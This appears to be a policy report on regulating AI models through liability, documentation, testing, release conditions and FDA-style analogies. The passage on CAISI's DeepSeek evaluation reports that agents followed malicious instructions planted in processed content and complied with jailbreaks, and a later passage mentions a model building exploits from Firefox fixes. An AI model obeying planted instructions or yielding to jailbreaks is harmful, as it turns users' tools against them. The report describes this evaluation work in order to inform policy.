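The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive covers software however a company supplies it, including through the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

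The text published by the Council of the European Union (2024) limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and loss of data. Discrimination does not trigger liability by itself, and neither does pure economic loss, so the text will not help an older applicant seeking the salary from a job they never got.

A similar weakness in the model could be expensive in a medical product. Suppose a firm builds a symptom checker on the model, and the developer's tests show that the model misses a dangerous illness twice as often in older patients. If the checker wrongly reassures a patient who becomes seriously ill as a result, the patient could claim against the firm, and also against the developer if the model was a defective component that made the checker defective.

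If the patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order the firm or the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the developer's test results, and must presume that the product is defective if they fail to comply. A defendant can escape liability by proving that the defect was undiscoverable given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, but that would be very hard if the developer had already discovered it. Because this standard is objective, a firm gains little by not asking for the results, and so does a developer by not running an obvious test, although the patient would then need other evidence.

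Under the Council's text, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A specific warning might still help a model's developer shift responsibility. The developer is not liable for the model if it can prove that the defect came from the design of a symptom checker built on it, and a document advising against using the model for diagnosis would support that argument.

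The directive puts this pressure mainly on manufacturers. A hospital that only uses the symptom checker is not a manufacturer, though it could become one by substantially modifying the product, and other laws may make it liable. The firm that built the checker is also responsible for the open-source components it integrates, even if the volunteers who wrote them are exempt. It therefore has reason to examine free models more carefully, although Article 53 may not entitle it to any documentation for them.

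The directive works through national laws, which many countries have been slow to pass. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its law, while ten other member states had published drafts. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not published a draft, though the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline. A patient generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until national law implements it.

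Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but Jones Day notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Since AI products change often, many could soon fall under the new rules. Claims outside the directive will still depend on national law. Micallef Grimaud (2026) explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in the ordinary rules, but withdrew it in 2025.

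### The quality of the documentation

Much of the documentation that developers publish voluntarily is too vague to help shape how AI is deployed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits, but only 376 had safety-specific fields and 106 had an acceptable-use policy.

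The researchers also searched the cards for words associated with different risks, and found terms relating to harmful bias for 183 of the 500 models. A screening firm choosing among them would therefore find nothing on the subject for almost two-thirds. Even the cards that contain these terms may not help much, because a keyword does not show that anyone ran a test. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often relied on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, without explaining what the developer had tested or how the model had failed.

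Many model cards do not disclose whether the developer trained the model on another model's outputs. A firm that switched suppliers to avoid a bias could therefore unknowingly choose a model that had inherited the same bias. Someone who modifies a model can also publish the new version without the original warnings.

Developers of closed models do not necessarily disclose more than developers of open ones. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the criteria and added companies, so the fall does not mean that every developer became more secretive. Companies revealed particularly little about training data and how people used their models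 after release. Both matter a great deal to anyone trying to predict how a model will behave in a new product.

There is little evidence that buyers reward good documentation. Chae and colleagues found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its model card covered governance. The developer's identity was a much better predictor, and Meta and Google tended to include more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen. However, downloads are a poor measure of what careful buyers want, since a hobbyist who tries a model once counts as much as a bank that spends months assessing it.

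In an earlier experiment, described in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards*, Liang and colleagues (2024) added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. A detailed card also makes a model easier to install, so the increase does not show that anyone read about the model's risks. Chae and colleagues still regard the effect of documentation on misuse as an open question, and suggest experiments on how downstream developers behave.

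### American tests of Chinese models

A government can also test models itself and publish the results, instead of relying on what developers choose to disclose. In September 2025, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose model weights anyone can download. CAISI has no power to ban a model or tell a company which one to buy.

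One evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. When the testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

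These results would help a firm choose a model for an agent that reads incoming email. Their source was not neutral, because the Trump administration had a policy of promoting American AI, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the evaluation to warn against relying on foreign models. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so other researchers can repeat many of the tests.

It is difficult to show that CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek changed what governments bought. Texas and New York had banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, more than seven months before CAISI published its results. Their concerns were mainly about Chinese access to data and possible surveillance. An agency in either state that avoided DeepSeek after the evaluation might have been obeying the ban rather than responding to the results.

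The evaluation gave buyers a reason for caution even if they run DeepSeek's weights on their own servers. Doing so can keep their data out of China, but the model may still obey a malicious instruction in an email. To measure the effect of this information, researchers would need to study buyers that were free to choose DeepSeek, and compare how their purchases of DeepSeek and of Chinese models CAISI had not tested changed after September 2025. They would also have to account for changes in price and quality.

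Download figures do not suggest a general retreat from Chinese models. In January 2026, Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 that Chae and colleagues studied. This is weak evidence about CAISI's influence, however, because the September evaluation concerned DeepSeek and the downloads are worldwide.

### Employers that cannot or will not act

Public bodies can make disclosure more effective by buying only from suppliers that meet a checklist. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* examines two such checklists, one from the Canadian government and one from the World Economic Forum. Both cover matters such as bias in the training data and monitoring after deployment. Experts can already check whether some groups are under-represented in a labelled dataset. They are much less able to tell from a data-quality score how a model will perform in use, or to check a model's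 training data when they have access only to the model.

Many employers have no qualified experts to do the checking, although the article assumes that buyers do. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to help consumers, but argue that model cards are for people with more technical skill. That argument is reasonable for the screening firm, but the retail chain's recruitment manager is more like a consumer, and may not know whether an 18% error rate is unusual or what to do about it.

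The EU's 2026 amendments both worsen and ease this problem. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning. But the amendments also let deployers process sensitive personal data, such as applicants' ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A retail chain with the skill to check its own results for bias therefore faces fewer legal obstacles.

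An employer that understands a developer's test results may still not act on them if the errors cost it nothing. Suppose 1,000 qualified people over 55 apply to the chain for 50 vacancies, along with many younger applicants. The product wrongly rejects 180 of the older applicants, 90 more than it would at its error rate for younger ones. The chain still fills all 50 vacancies with qualified people, so it has little commercial reason to read the rejected CVs.

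## How developers and deployers respond to model-level rules

A rule on AI models, such as a requirement that developers test for hiring bias and correct what they find, changes what is profitable for developers and their customers. They may respond in ways the regulator did not intend. They can pass the cost or the restriction on to someone else, switch to a model the rule does not cover, or withhold a product from the jurisdiction that made the rule. Each response can further the regulator's aims or defeat them.

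| Response | When it helps | When it defeats the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Passing it on | The developer supplies only those screening firms that test their own products | The developer forbids hiring uses in its terms, never checks, and corrects nothing |
| Switching | Screening firms leave a biased model for a fairer one | They move to a biased open-weight model that nobody has tested |
| Withholding | A biased model never reaches the country's employers | Employers lose a model that was fairer than their recruiters |

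Customers can also pass demands up the supply chain. Sharma argues in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* that many AI vendors outside the EU will first encounter the Act through a customer's questionnaire rather than a regulator's letter. The questions mostly concern the rules for high-risk uses. The EU has postponed those rules, but customers buy on their own schedules and may ask anyway. A screening firm that has to answer will probably ask its model's developer some of the same questions.

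### A game between a developer and a downstream firm

Passing safety work to another firm does not always make the finished product safer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to work out when it makes the product less safe. Their game has two players, a developer of a general-purpose model and a downstream firm that adapts the model for one field. Before they start, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The game then proceeds as follows:

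1. The two firms agree how they will divide the revenue.
2. The developer decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance, or quits.
3. The downstream firm sees the result and decides how much to add, or quits.
4. The finished product earns more revenue the safer and better it is, and the firms divide that revenue. If either has quit, both get nothing.

Each firm's profit is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own investment. This cost rises with the square of the investment, so investing twice as much costs four times as much.

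A simpler version of the game leaves out performance. Let *d* be the level of safety that the developer reaches and *s* the safety of the finished product. If the firms split the revenue equally and each unit of safety earns one unit of revenue, their profits are:

- developer: *s*/2 − *d*²
- downstream firm: *s*/2 − (*s* − *d*)²

Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25 to the product's safety, because beyond that point extra safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety reaches 0.50, and each firm earns about 0.188.

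Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the firms were already achieving. The developer can then stop investing in safety, leaving the downstream firm to supply all 0.49. This costs the downstream firm 0.240, slightly less than its half of the revenue, 0.245, so it is still worth staying in business. The developer also receives 0.245 but spends nothing. The rule was meant to raise safety, but it has lowered it from 0.50 to 0.49.

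The developer can cut back on safety only because the rule guarantees that someone else will make up the difference. Without the rule, the downstream firm would add 0.25 to safety whatever it received, so any safety the developer left out would be missing from the finished product, along with the revenue from it.

Laufer and colleagues' formulas give these results for other minimum levels:

| Minimum level of safety | Developer contributes | Finished product | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
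|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the product | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the product | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the product alone lowers safety, and the lowest minimums in that range lower it most. A minimum of 0.38 cuts safety by almost a quarter. A minimum of 0.60 raises safety, but the developer leaves so much of the work to the downstream firm that the firm makes no profit.

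A regulator that sets one minimum for many different products could easily set it below the level the safest of them already exceed, though it would rarely do so on purpose. In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues give an example in which a single minimum for three fields reduces safety in all three.

### What the game implies for rules on developers

A regulator limited to models can set a safety minimum for the developer alone, and in this game such a rule never backfires, because the developer has no earlier firm to rely on and the downstream firm builds on whatever it receives. In the example, the rule raises the product's safety to 0.75 but costs the developer a third of its profit. If the regulator set the developer's minimum above about 0.68, the developer would quit and there would be no product.

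Well-chosen minimums for both firms do better still, since safety doubles and both firms earn more than without regulation. The firms could not reach this outcome by promising each other to invest more. Once the developer had contributed 0.50, the downstream firm could earn 0.313 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.250 if it kept its promise to add 0.50. The developer would expect this and hold back, but the rule makes both promises credible.

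Under the EU's plans for hiring software, the main duties will fall on the CV-screening firm from December 2027, while the developer of its model will have to do little about hiring bias beyond documentation. If the screening firm's duties demand no more than careful firms already do, the developer could drop its own tests for hiring bias and leave that work to its customers.

Whether it would do so depends on several assumptions in the game, including that the two firms' work is interchangeable. In practice, a screening firm may be unable to fix a fault that arose in training, and its fine-tuning can damage safeguards, a problem that Laufer and colleagues mention but leave for later work. If the downstream firm can't replace what the developer leaves out, the developer risks having no product to sell.

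Another assumption of the game is that safer products earn more. If buyers paid nothing extra for safety, the developer would contribute none even without regulation, so it would have nothing to withdraw under a weak rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring can occur whenever unregulated firms would invest something in both safety and performance, provided that costs follow the pattern above and improving one does not raise the cost of the other too much. Hiring may not meet the first condition, because employers lose little when software wrongly rejects good applicants.

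The most important assumption is probably that the downstream firm cannot switch suppliers and receives a fixed share of the revenue. A real firm whose profit fell from 0.188 to 0.005 would look for another supplier or demand a better price. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a game in which one developer supplies several competing firms and negotiates its fees after investing in safety. In that game, a weak minimum safety standard for the finished product has no effect, but a stricter one raises safety.

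The two games seem to differ mainly because of how the developer gets paid. Tsoy's developer receives a fee that depends on what the model is worth to each customer after that customer's spending on safety, so if it leaves more work to its customers, it earns less. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the developer gets its share of the revenue no matter how much the downstream firm has to spend. (Many small customers actually pay a published price for each unit of text, which fits neither game very well.)

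Tsoy does not conclude that the market provides enough safety. The developer may invest less in safety than its customers as a group would like, because each negotiates separately and the fees reflect only part of what they gain. Very strict rules can also drive the developer out of the market or stop firms from using the model. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement.

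Neither paper tests its game against the behaviour of real developers. Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law. The game is a good reason to check what developers stop doing when a rule for their customers takes effect, but not yet a reason to expect the worst outcome.

### How soon customers can switch

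Both games have only one developer, so nobody in them can switch to another model. Real customers can, and they may save money by doing so. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI compared costs on tasks that both Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge two newer Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

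A firm that screens CVs has little need for the newest model, because older ones can already compare a CV with a job description. If a regulator delayed a new model over hiring bias, the firm could keep using an old one or download another. Delaying a release does much more to limit the use of abilities that only the most advanced models have, because customers who want those abilities must wait for a substitute.

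The latest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On 16 October 2026, it put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability averaged four months from January to May 2026.

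The true gap may be longer than these averages, because developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on the public ones, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. AISI's figures could instead overstate the gap, since it did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models.

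These figures allow a rough estimate of how long a release condition can keep an ability from the public. Suppose a developer has a model with a new hacking ability ready on 1 January, and an open-weight model will match it on 1 August. A 60-day review would keep the ability from the public for 60 days, while a permanent ban would do so for seven months, until the open-weight model arrives. In general, the regulator gains the delay it imposes or the gap between the two models, whichever is shorter. With the October estimate, even a permanent ban on one developer's model would gain about six or seven months.

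That is closer to an upper limit if the rule covers only one developer, because a closed rival may catch up sooner. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability from two models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A condition on Anthropic alone might have gained very little time unless OpenAI had also limited access to its model. But holding a model back could also lengthen the gap, because other companies cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot use.

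Progress is also uneven. If the gap between open and closed models stayed constant, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due around October or November 2026. But AISI warned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would repeat the jumps seen in April 2026. CAISI, the US testing centre, considered GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

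AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but as with staged access, it helps only if they use that time to fix their software. Defenders also have to deal with the open models that already exist. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM 5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

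Rules that leave out open-weight models make it easier for customers to switch away from regulated ones. The White House's voluntary framework covers some closed models but no open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In June the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within weeks the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, whose weights it later published. The timing does not show that the restriction caused any customer to switch, but Kimi K3 was available to those who wanted an alternative.

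### Products withheld from Europe

Developers have released some AI products late in the EU, or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11% of these models later in the EU than in the US, or withheld them from the EU altogether. The equivalent figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest EU rate, at about 26%.

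The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially the rules on training models with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period studied, and the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026, after that period ended.

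In 2023 Google postponed its Bard chatbot after the Irish data protection regulator raised concerns, according to CEPA, a think tank. In 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model on Epoch AI's index, reached European users of its web app 71 days late, though businesses could build on it from the start.

In spring 2025, TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported that Meta had released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and that Meta's chatbot had arrived there 18 months after its American launch. The headline is misleading about at least one of the article's examples, because Apple blamed the late arrival of Apple Intelligence on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms.

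In June 2026, Apple cited the same law when it said it would not launch its new Siri AI system in the EU, according to Gript, an Irish news site. GovAI's count would not include this case, because it covers neither Apple nor the products that companies build around their models. Among the releases it covers, GovAI found that no developer delayed or withheld a publicly released model from the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. Several models went only to selected organisations, and in June American export controls cut Europeans off from Fable 5. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now limit Europe's access to advanced AI more than European regulation does.

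Companies have an interest in blaming regulation for product delays. CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect them of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being careful. GovAI relied on public sources to identify the causes of delays, so its results may partly reflect what companies chose to say. The comparison with the UK is more informative, because the UK's data protection law is very similar to the EU's but delays there were less common. GovAI attributes the difference to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If that is right, the AI Office could prevent some delays by answering developers' questions early.

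Whether a model-level regulator should worry about withholding depends on the harm it wants to prevent. If a developer keeps a biased hiring model out of the EU, European applicants are safe from that model. If it keeps out a model that is good at hacking, criminals elsewhere can still use the model against European companies, whose own security teams cannot use it for defence. The AI Office also loses much of its authority over a model that is not on the EU market. (If a firm brings such a model into the EU despite the developer's exclusion, that firm may take on the provider's duties.)

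### Applying one jurisdiction's rules everywhere

A developer can also respond to a strict rule by following it worldwide. Scholars call this the Brussels effect when the rule comes from the EU. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which firms follow EU rules outside the EU without having to, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. The paper is a forecast written before the EU passed the AI Act, and there is still little measured evidence of how often either effect has occurred with AI models.

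The de facto effect depends largely on the developer's costs and revenue. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year in the EU, and an EU rule requires it to remove certain material from its training data. Doing so for every customer would cost $30 million, while training a separate model for Europe would cost $80 million. The developer would probably change the model for everyone. If both options cost more than $100 million, it would leave the EU. But if the rule only required a filter, the developer could turn it on only for European users and avoid annoying customers elsewhere.

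Rules about training are more likely to spread than rules about filters, prices or the look of an app. A restriction can also spread because a company can't tell users apart. For example, the American ban on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off Americans too.

Published documents spread most easily because anyone can read them. The AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that many of the available summaries lacked important details. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a large and regularly updated collection of web pages, but did not say which version, so readers could not tell which pages the models had learned from. American and Indian firms choosing a model can read the same summaries as European firms, but the same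 details are missing.

Reports to regulators spread less easily. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the public as well as to the AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. If it had told only the Office, regulators and customers in other countries would have learned of the attack only if the Office or OpenAI chose to tell them.

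## Medicines and medical devices: regulating the product but not the doctor

Regulators with narrow mandates existed long before AI. Many control what a company may sell but have little say over what buyers do with it. Three questions help to predict how far such a regulator can influence use:

1. Can it bind the user, or only the company that makes the product?
2. Can users get round a restriction on the product, for example by buying it for a permitted purpose and using it for another?
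3. Does it learn how people actually use the product?

In the CV-screening example, the EU's AI Office does poorly on all three. It cannot give the retail chain orders, the screening firm can switch to another model, and the Office knows little about hiring beyond what the developer knows. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a useful comparison because it has much stronger powers over products and can keep them off the market, but generally must leave their use to doctors.

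### Approved for one use, prescribed for another

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must give the FDA evidence that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use, or "indication". If the FDA approves the drug, the label lists that use, the dose and the known risks. Doctors can still, in general, legally prescribe the drug "off-label", such as for another condition or for an age group the label does not cover, but the manufacturer usually may not promote those uses.

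For medical devices, Congress wrote this freedom into section 396 of the federal food and drug law, which protects a practitioner's authority to use any legally marketed device "for any condition or disease". The freedom is useful because evidence for a new use may appear years before anyone updates the label, and a company has little reason to pay for new trials of an old drug that competitors can copy. Without off-label prescribing, many children and people with rare diseases would have no drug treatment. Congress has made a few exceptions, such as human growth hormone, which the law restricts to approved purposes.

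In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) compared doctors' diagnoses with the approved uses of 160 common drugs. According to HealthDay's *Off label prescribing common in doctors offices*, they estimated that doctors prescribed or recommended these drugs off-label about 150 million times in 2001, or 21% of the total. The share reached 46% for heart drugs and for anticonvulsants. About 73% of the off-label use had little or no scientific support, rising to 96% for psychiatric drugs.

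Rates are much higher for some patients. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates that 50% to 75% of cancer treatments are off-label, and that 62% of children's outpatient visits led to an off-label prescription. A more recent study, *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025), estimated that at least 85% of the roughly 24 million US trazodone prescriptions in 2019 were for something other than depression, which the FDA approved the drug to treat in 1981. Doctors often prescribe it for insomnia and anxiety, although its value for these conditions is uncertain.

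Radley's figures also mean that 79% of use stayed within the label. Not all of that is due to the FDA, because companies seek approval for the uses they expect doctors to want most. But the approval process produces evidence that doctors and insurers would otherwise lack, so it probably influences many decisions that the FDA cannot make.

The FDA does not automatically learn about the rest. Radley and colleagues relied on data from IMS Health, a commercial firm. According to Dartmouth Medicine, they called for more monitoring after approval to identify off-label prescribing that lacks evidence.

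### A ban on one use of a device

The FDA's most direct attempt to stop a particular use of a device concerned the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts, which treats people with severe mental disabilities. Some of its patients have broken their own bones or blinded themselves. The centre treated about a fifth of its patients with a device that gives an electric shock through the skin, to discourage them from hurting themselves or attacking others. It makes the devices itself, and no other US facility uses them for this purpose.

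The FDA proposed a ban in 2016 and completed it in March 2020. It had found risks of burns, tissue damage and post-traumatic stress, and only weak evidence of lasting benefit. The ban covered devices intended for self-injurious or aggressive behaviour, but left similar devices available for other purposes, such as helping people to stop smoking. Smokers can usually turn the device off themselves, whereas the centre's patients often had no control over it and some could not tell anyone what it was doing to them.

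The centre and some patients' families sued, and in July 2021 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the ban by two votes to one. The majority's reasoning in the D.C. Circuit's *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021) had three main steps:

1. Section 396 bars the FDA from limiting a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition.
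2. The shock device was still legally marketed, because practitioners could use it for smoking.
3. Banning it for self-injury limited that authority, so the FDA had no power to do so.

The FDA thought it odd that it could ban a device completely but could not ban just its most dangerous use. The majority replied that a greater power does not always include a lesser one, citing the US Attorney General, who can ban certain drugs altogether but cannot forbid particular uses that a state accepts as legitimate medicine. It also stressed that states traditionally regulate medical practice. Massachusetts already required several practitioners, a peer review, a human rights committee and a court to approve the treatment.

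Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, arguing that a device could be legally marketed for one use but not for another. The FDA already regulates some devices this way. One type of electrical brain stimulator, for instance, needs a much more demanding approval if its maker intends it to treat depression rather than insomnia. He objected that the majority's reading would force the FDA either to ban a useful treatment or to allow a dangerous one.

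The dissent would have led to a more sensible result, but the majority had reason to be cautious. If the FDA could treat each combination of a device and a use as a separate device, it might ban any off-label use it disliked, and section 396 would protect very little. Srinivasan also relied partly on a rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abolished that rule in 2024, so a regulator making the same argument today would have a weaker case.

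### What Congress changed, and what it left undecided

The full appeals court refused to rehear the case in December 2021, according to Disability Scoop's *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021). A year later Congress amended the law, and the U.S. Code's *Banned devices* section now lets the FDA ban a device for "one or more intended uses". Under the section, a device banned for a particular use is not legally marketed when intended for that use, which is essentially the dissent's reading.

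Congress gave the FDA the power to ban this use of the device but did not ban it itself. In 2022 the House had passed a bill to ban it, but the Senate never passed the bill, according to Mother Jones' *FDA may finally make it illegal to shock autistic kids as punishment* (2026).

The FDA used its new power to propose the ban again in March 2024. Almost 800 people and groups commented, most of them in favour. An FDA official estimated that around 50 people had treatment plans that allowed for the shocks, according to RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices*. The FDA's agenda later listed a final rule for May 2026, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026). The FDA made no decision that month, according to JBizNews' *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out*, and none had been publicly reported by early December.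 The FDA still has no ban in force more than ten years after it first proposed one, although only one facility uses the shocks.

The state, which does regulate medical practice, has not stopped the shocks either. Mother Jones reports that Massachusetts's highest court ruled in 2023 that the centre could continue. But the FDA points out in *Banned Devices; Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2024) that the court considered only whether a lower-court judge had acted within her discretion, on evidence from 2016 and earlier.

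The same document shows how much the FDA depends on the centre for information. When the FDA looked for new research after the first ban, it found five studies. The centre's staff had written or co-written four of them, largely using patient data the FDA had already seen. The FDA also thinks reports of harm are probably incomplete.

A ban on an intended use is easiest to apply when one organisation both makes and uses the product, as the centre does. If a doctor bought a device sold to help people quit smoking and used it to treat a patient's self-injury, the maker could truthfully say that it never intended that use. The new wording weakens the doctor's protection under section 396, but the FDA would still have to find the doctor and prove what the doctor was using the device for. Similarly, the AI Office can more easily shape deployment when developers build products on their own models.

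The case also shows drafters of AI laws that a power to remove a product from the market may not include a power to forbid one of its uses. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but does not mention particular uses. A developer might therefore challenge an order aimed at a single use, though its argument would be weaker than the centre's because the Act has no equivalent of section 396. The FRONTIER Act would avoid the problem by expressly allowing orders limited to particular purposes.

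### Conditions on who can prescribe a drug

The FDA can influence doctors more effectively by controlling their access to a drug. Since 2007, Congress has let it require manufacturers to run safety programmes for risky drugs. Under the strictest programmes, a manufacturer can supply a drug only through doctors and pharmacies that enrol and accept certain conditions. The FDA's order binds the manufacturer, but a doctor who refuses the conditions cannot prescribe the drug. This resembles staged access to an AI model.

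One such programme covers fast-acting forms of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, which patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for sudden cancer pain in patients who have developed a tolerance by taking opioids regularly. Even one dose can stop a person without that tolerance from breathing. From 2012, doctors prescribing these products to outpatients had to pass a knowledge test, enrol in the programme and sign an agreement with each patient.

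Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019) examined the results in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products*, published in the medical journal JAMA. They used a freedom of information request to obtain nearly 5,000 pages of FDA documents, including six annual assessments of the programme. These contained surveys of doctors, pharmacists and patients, and analyses of insurance claims showing which other opioids patients had received.

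Most people surveyed knew the main rules, but claims data suggested that between about 35% and 55% of patients prescribed the drugs were not opioid-tolerant. The FDA had this information but did not require substantial changes to the programme.

The true share may have been somewhat lower, because insurance claims can miss opioids that patients paid for themselves or received in hospital. The analysis also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much worse prescribing might have been without the programme. But it does show that enrolment was a poor substitute for checking the patient. Doctors showed in a test that they knew the rule, but nothing in the process reliably confirmed that their patients met it. In December 2020, the FDA began requiring doctors to document a patient's tolerance with each outpatient prescription, and pharmacies to verify it before supplying the drug.

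### Warnings and their side effects

A boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label, does not stop a doctor from prescribing the drug. In October 2004, the FDA ordered one for antidepressants because trials had linked them to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. The agency wanted doctors to weigh this risk and watch young patients closely.

*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) followed millions of members of 11 US health plans from 2000 to 2010 and compared trends before and after the warnings.

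| Age group | Antidepressant use, second year after the warnings | Poisonings with psychiatric drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 17 | Down 31.0% | Up 21.7% |
| 18 to 29 | Down 24.3% | Up 33.7% |
| 30 to 64 | Down 14.5% | No significant change |

The percentages compare actual figures with those that earlier trends would have predicted. Deaths by suicide did not change significantly in any age group.

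The warning seems to have reached doctors and patients, since use fell sharply even though the FDA had not banned anything. Use also fell among adults over 30, though the warning was not about them. Lu and colleagues suggest that some young people went without treatment they needed, and that suicide attempts may have increased as a result.

The evidence for that last step is weaker. Lu and colleagues used poisonings as an indirect measure of suicide attempts, but some poisonings are accidents and many attempts involve other methods. They also could not separate the effect of the FDA's warnings from the effect of the alarming news coverage.

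A regulator that publishes a model's faults could have the same difficulty. If the AI Office announced that a model wrongly rejected 18% of qualified older applicants, some employers might add human checks, as the office would hope. Others might stop using screening software, including products that treated older applicants better than their own recruiters did. Publishing the recruiters' error rate alongside the model's would help employers choose, but few have measured how often their recruiters make the same mistake.

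### How far the comparison with AI goes

The FDA can leave decisions about use to doctors partly because others supervise them. A doctor has medical training and a licence that a state board can take away, and an injured patient can sue. A recruiter, however, needs no licence to rank applicants with AI. Their employer must obey discrimination law, but nobody tests whether its staff understand the software before they use it. If anything, off-label prescribing suggests that a product regulator with no power over use needs another institution to supervise the users, so it is a poor argument for leaving the users of AI alone.

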